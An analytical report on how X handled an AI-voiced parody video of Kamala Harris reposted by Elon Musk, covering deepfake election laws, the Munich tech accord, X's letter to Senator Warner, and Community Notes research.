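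X cites the Harris video in its brief as an example of a hard case. It writes that some people would reasonably call the video satire, while Newsom's statements suggest he thought platforms would have to remove it. This is a fair point about the law, but X's reviewers already had to consider much the same questions about satire and confusion under its own policy in July 2024. Under that policy, X could decide in its own time, and nobody could sue over the result.

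The Babylon Bee, Kohls and others want the Ninth Circuit to rule on free speech as well. They say California never proved that the content it targets has deceived any voter. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

That appeal concerns only AB 2655. It is unclear whether California also appealed the judgment against AB 2839 or plans to replace the law. The state's older ban on deceptive media about candidates was due to expire on 1 January 2027.

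### Minnesota

Kohls had less success challenging a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before an election. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Kohls v. Ellison* that he lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown enough of a threat to himself to bring the case. His parody labels weakened his claim because Minnesota's law covers only deepfakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and a video openly labeled as parody is unlikely to qualify. The same labels had not removed the threat in California, because AB 2839 required a specific disclosure that he refused to use.

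Minnesota's law therefore distinguishes the two posts more clearly than either California law does. Kohls's label helps to keep the original post outside the ban, while a defence of Musk's repost would have to rely on the script's absurdity. The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. X Corp. has challenged it in a separate suit, but an early attempt to block the law failed in December 2025.

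## What X pledged on deceptive AI election content, and how it handled this video

AB 2655 would have compelled X to label or remove some election deepfakes. X had already voluntarily promised something similar in February 2024, when it signed the Munich accord with other technology companies. On 7 June, seven weeks before the repost, it sent a US senator a letter explaining how it was carrying out the accord. The accord left X so much discretion that its inaction over the repost is hard to call a breach, but the letter was more specific, and X does not seem to have done what it described there.

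### What the signatories agreed to

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) concerns what it calls Deceptive AI Election Content. The term covers "convincing" AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter how candidates, election officials or other important figures in an election look, sound or act. It also covers AI-generated media that misinforms people about when, where or how to vote.

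Two of the signatories' eight commitments bear directly on the Harris video. Under commitment 3, companies seek to detect deceptive AI election content on their platforms if it is meant for the public and "could be mistaken as real". They might use detection software, read the markers that some AI tools attach to files, let creators disclose their use of AI, or take reports from the public.

Under commitment 4, companies seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect, in a way consistent with free expression and safety. The suggested measures include publishing a policy and adding context to realistic AI media so people can tell what it is. Platforms also agree to consider a post's context and to protect satire, political speech, and educational, documentary and artistic work.

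The companies promised only to "seek" to do things, in line with their own policies, and the accord lists measures that a response "may include" without requiring any of them. It describes itself as a voluntary framework and provides for no audit or penalty. It covers steps "through 2024", so it applied to the presidential election that November but not to the 2026 midterms. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 senior lawmakers were again urging social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against deceptive AI content.

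### X's letter to Senator Warner

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories in May 2024 to ask what they had done. Wifredo Fernández, X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada, replied that X was well equipped to fight manipulated media, including deepfakes, and would put "visible labels on any such content" that a credible source had debunked (Fernández, 2024).

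The letter also summarised X's rule on misleading media, but left out the exemption for satire. X was working on features that would let users label their own posts as AI-generated, and was "exploring" ways to detect such material itself. In March 2026, 21 months later, X was still only testing a switch for the user labels.

Much of the letter was about Community Notes. X had more than 500,000 contributors in 70 countries and had shown over 37,000 notes in 2023 and another 29,000 in the first four months of 2024. Users had seen the 2024 notes more than nine billion times. Fernández cited outside research in which users reposted a post 61 per cent less often once it had a note. He also wrote that in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, notes had appeared a median of five hours after the post. That example was favourable, since *GitSearch* (2026), a paper on using AI to write notes, cites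 a median of 17 hours for notes to reach consensus.

### How a note reaches a post

*Rated Not Helpful* (2024), a critical study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, says that in 2024 anyone could sign up as a Community Notes contributor if they had a phone number, an account more than six months old and no recent rule violations. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. They can write their own once enough of their ratings match the notes' eventual status.

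A new note starts as "needs more ratings", and only contributors can see it. Once it has at least five ratings, an algorithm assesses it, giving more weight to contributors with a good record and checking for agreement between people who have disagreed about earlier notes. A note that only one political camp finds helpful therefore stays hidden, however many ratings it gets. If the algorithm finds enough agreement that a note is helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post. A note's status locks after two weeks.

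A parody post can still receive a note. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduces the form that contributors fill in, and the reasons they can tick include that a post is a joke or satire that people might take as fact and that it contains a digitally altered photo or video. Both reasons would have fit the repost.

Contributors with a strong record can also write a note about a picture or video itself rather than a single post. If raters find the note helpful, X's software also shows it on other posts it finds with the same media. Fernández told Warner that about 3,500 of these media notes were appearing on more than 331,000 posts. One successful note on the Harris video could have appeared on Musk's repost, Kohls's original and any copies. Raters judge a media note separately on each post, so they could have decided it was unnecessary on Kohls's post, which already had a label.

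It is slightly unclear whether this feature worked for videos in July 2024. X wrote in its letter to the senator that the feature "supports posts with a single image" and that the company was working on extending it to video. But SlashGear's *Twitter's Community Notes Are Getting A Massive Video Expansion* (2023) quotes X's September 2023 announcement that notes on videos would appear on posts with matching videos. The single-image limit matches the description of the feature at launch in Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, so X probably copied an out-of-date passage into the letter.

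### Applying the accord to the two posts

Kohls's original post is probably not Deceptive AI Election Content. The cloned voice is convincing, but the post says "PARODY" in capitals, so it is hardly deceptive. The accord's introduction also describes the danger as media that people make and spread without disclosing what it is.

Musk's repost is harder to classify because it had no such disclosure. Commitment 3 applies to content that "could be mistaken as real", a lower threshold than the one in X's own policy, which requires likely widespread confusion. Some of the repost's viewers could surely have mistaken it for a real advertisement. X needed no special technology to detect it, since Kohls had declared the video a parody that morning and users were proposing notes on the repost the same night. It is harder to judge whether X responded appropriately.

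One can argue that X was right to leave the repost alone, because the accord protects satire and political expression, and the video is both. The script is so absurd that the video is arguably neither "convincing" nor deceptive, however real the voice sounds. The signatories also promised to act in line with their own policies, so X could point to its exemption for satire that does not cause significant confusion.

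The case for a label is that the accord's signatories agreed to consider context, and Musk had removed the context that identified the video as satire. His post presented a realistic clone of a candidate's voice under campaign branding, and he had endorsed her opponent. Although the satire clause is a good reason to leave such a video up, it is a weak reason not to label it. X could have added a short notice that the voice was AI-generated, and everyone could still have seen the joke. Commitment 4 gives almost exactly this measure as an example.

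I find no sign that anyone has settled this between X and its critics, but the case for a label is the stronger one.

 The accord does not turn that into an obligation, because it only lists context as something a response may include.

X's letter to Warner is harder to explain away, because it said X would add a visible label to content debunked by a credible source. Within days, Kohls and two outside specialists had confirmed that the video used AI, which may count as such a debunking. X could reply that the sentence was shorthand for its full policy, which exempts satire, since taken literally the promise would also cover Kohls's labelled post. But Warner could not have known about that exemption from the letter.

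The letter presented staff labels and Community Notes as separate measures, so X could still have labeled the video when Community Notes contributors failed to agree, even if it regarded Community Notes as its response. X did label another account's Harris deepfake that August. The signatories had acknowledged the importance of working without "favoritism towards individual candidates, parties, or ideologies". X never explained why it treated the two posts differently, which leaves it open to the suspicion that it made a special case of its owner's posts.

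### The Brennan Center's review

The fullest assessment of the accord is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the signing. It covers three occasions on which the 27 signatories could report their progress: Warner's request, a September 2024 update on the accord's website, and the Center's own inquiry that December. The Center scored each company on each commitment and kept the company's best score from the three occasions.

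X answered only Warner and has no entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), where other large platforms described what they were doing. Meta, for instance, required users to disclose realistic video or audio that they had digitally created or altered, and TikTok reported that more than 37 million creators had used its label for AI content. These descriptions also came from the companies themselves.

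In the Brennan Center's scoring table, X met one commitment, partly met four and did not meet three. It partly met those on detection, transparency, work with civil society and public awareness. On detection, the reviewers credited X's safety teams and its reporting channels for election officials, but noted that X had mentioned no detection technology. X did not meet its commitments to develop technology to reduce the risk, assess AI models and cooperate with other companies. TikTok, which replied on all three occasions, met six commitments and partly met two.

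The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that X met only commitment 4, on addressing deceptive content. The reviewers accepted the companies' claims in good faith and did not check them against outside evidence. They also applied less scrutiny where the accord merely suggests what a company might do, as commitment 4 does. X met the commitment by describing its rules on misleading media, elections and impersonation, along with Community Notes. The score shows that X had a policy in June 2024, but not whether X enforced it in July, because X wrote its letter before Musk posted the Harris video and sent nothing afterwards.

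The low scores need similar care, because "not met" could also mean that a company had provided no information. The reviewers recorded that X had not addressed the commitment on technology, although its letter mentioned user labels and possible detection tools. That was perhaps harsh, but X had described only plans, not a finished product. More broadly, the Center criticizes the accord for setting no common measures of progress and giving outsiders no way to audit the companies' claims.

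### Whether the missing note was typical

The Center for Countering Digital Hate offers the most direct evidence on Community Notes during the campaign. Its researchers started with over a million notes and selected those from 1 January to 25 August 2024 that mentioned voting or elections. They then kept only posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings and whose claims independent fact-checkers had found false or misleading. This left 283 posts, with 2.9 billion views in total.

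For 209 of the 283 posts, or 74 per cent, contributors had proposed a note that the researchers judged accurate, but X was not showing it. All but one of these notes still needed more ratings, so raters had mostly failed to agree on them rather than rejected them. Only 20 posts displayed a note, and those posts had 13 times as many views as their notes.

The researchers cite, as one example, a hidden note on a post with an AI-generated Harris voice and 135 million views. They do not say who posted it, and they date it to 27 July, probably because of a time zone difference, but the view count fits Musk's repost. The note was therefore still missing after the first weekend.

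Keith Coleman, the X vice president who oversees Community Notes, replied that the system "maintains a high bar" to keep people's trust across perspectives, and that thousands of notes on elections and politics had cleared it that year, according to the Deccan Herald (2024). He and the study can both be right because, by design, the study covered misleading posts with heavily rated notes, which are likely to be the most contentious. Its 74 per cent therefore doesn't describe X as a whole, but corrections to these posts also matter most in an election.

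Counts from the end of the campaign are similarly low. Poynter (2024) reported that in the three days before the election, fewer than 6 per cent of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status, and only about 13 per cent concerned the election. Indicator examined 849 notes on 166 widely rated election posts from election day and found that raters had judged 24 of the notes helpful. However, many proposed notes are poor or duplicate each other, so the share of misleading posts that went uncorrected may be smaller than the share of notes that were not rated helpful.

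In August 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate identified 50 of Musk's election posts that fact-checkers had disputed. The posts had 1.2 billion views in total, and none had a note. Engadget's *Anti-hate group says Elon Musk continues to peddle election falsehoods on X* reported that the Harris video was among them. A later count, published by the Social Science Research Council, found 87 such posts with two billion views, again with no notes. If Musk's posts had received notes as often as the 283 posts in the larger study, about six of the 87 would have had one.

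The samples are not strictly comparable, and nothing in them shows that X's staff protected Musk. His posts may divide raters more than most, and some contributors may have thought the Harris video was an obvious joke that needed no note. X publishes the ratings, so someone could check how contributors voted on the Harris notes, but no such analysis seems to have appeared.

### AI-made political media on X

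The repost looks less typical when compared with other AI-made videos. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected over 150,000 posts with images or videos that contributors had flagged as misleading between 2021 and January 2026. They sorted the posts with keywords and an AI model, whose labels for AI-generated videos matched a manual check 87 per cent of the time.

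AI-generated videos took longer to get a first note, a median of 11.3 hours against about nine for real footage with a false caption. But raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36 per cent of them, compared with about 30 per cent for the other videos. The researchers suggest that visible flaws and detection tools give raters something objective to agree on. The Harris video's maker had said that it was AI-generated, which was better evidence than either, but still no note appeared. Raters probably disagreed about whether the video needed a note rather than whether the voice was real.

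Political deepfakes were a known problem on X before the accord. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024), in *The spread of synthetic media on X*, used Community Notes to find 556 posts with AI-generated media from December 2022 to September 2023. Most were harmless images, often satirical, but 58 per cent of the videos were political. The researchers warned that an outright ban could be excessive given the amount of satire, and favoured disclosing where content comes from.

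Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California analysed election posts on X from July to September 2024, a period that includes Musk's repost. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, they estimated that about 12 per cent of the images in these posts were AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared such images accounted for 80 per cent of them. The most influential sharers were more likely to lean right and to pay for X's Premium subscription.

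The 12 per cent figure is uncertain. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify AI images. It did well on a test set that was half AI-generated, but when most images are real, even a modest rate of false alarms would inflate the figure. The researchers also did not measure how many of the images misled anyone, or cover video or cloned voices. Still, a small number of prominent accounts were behind much of this material, so a platform could probably address much of it by dealing with those accounts consistently.

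X has since tried to increase the supply of notes. In September 2025 it began letting outside developers run AI programs that propose them, while human contributors still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026. On posts where both it and other writers proposed notes, it was first 60 per cent of the time. Only about 10 per cent of human-written notes with enough ratings to be judged were found helpful.

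Faster drafting would have done little for the Harris video, because the raters did not agree and the AI writers cannot make them agree.
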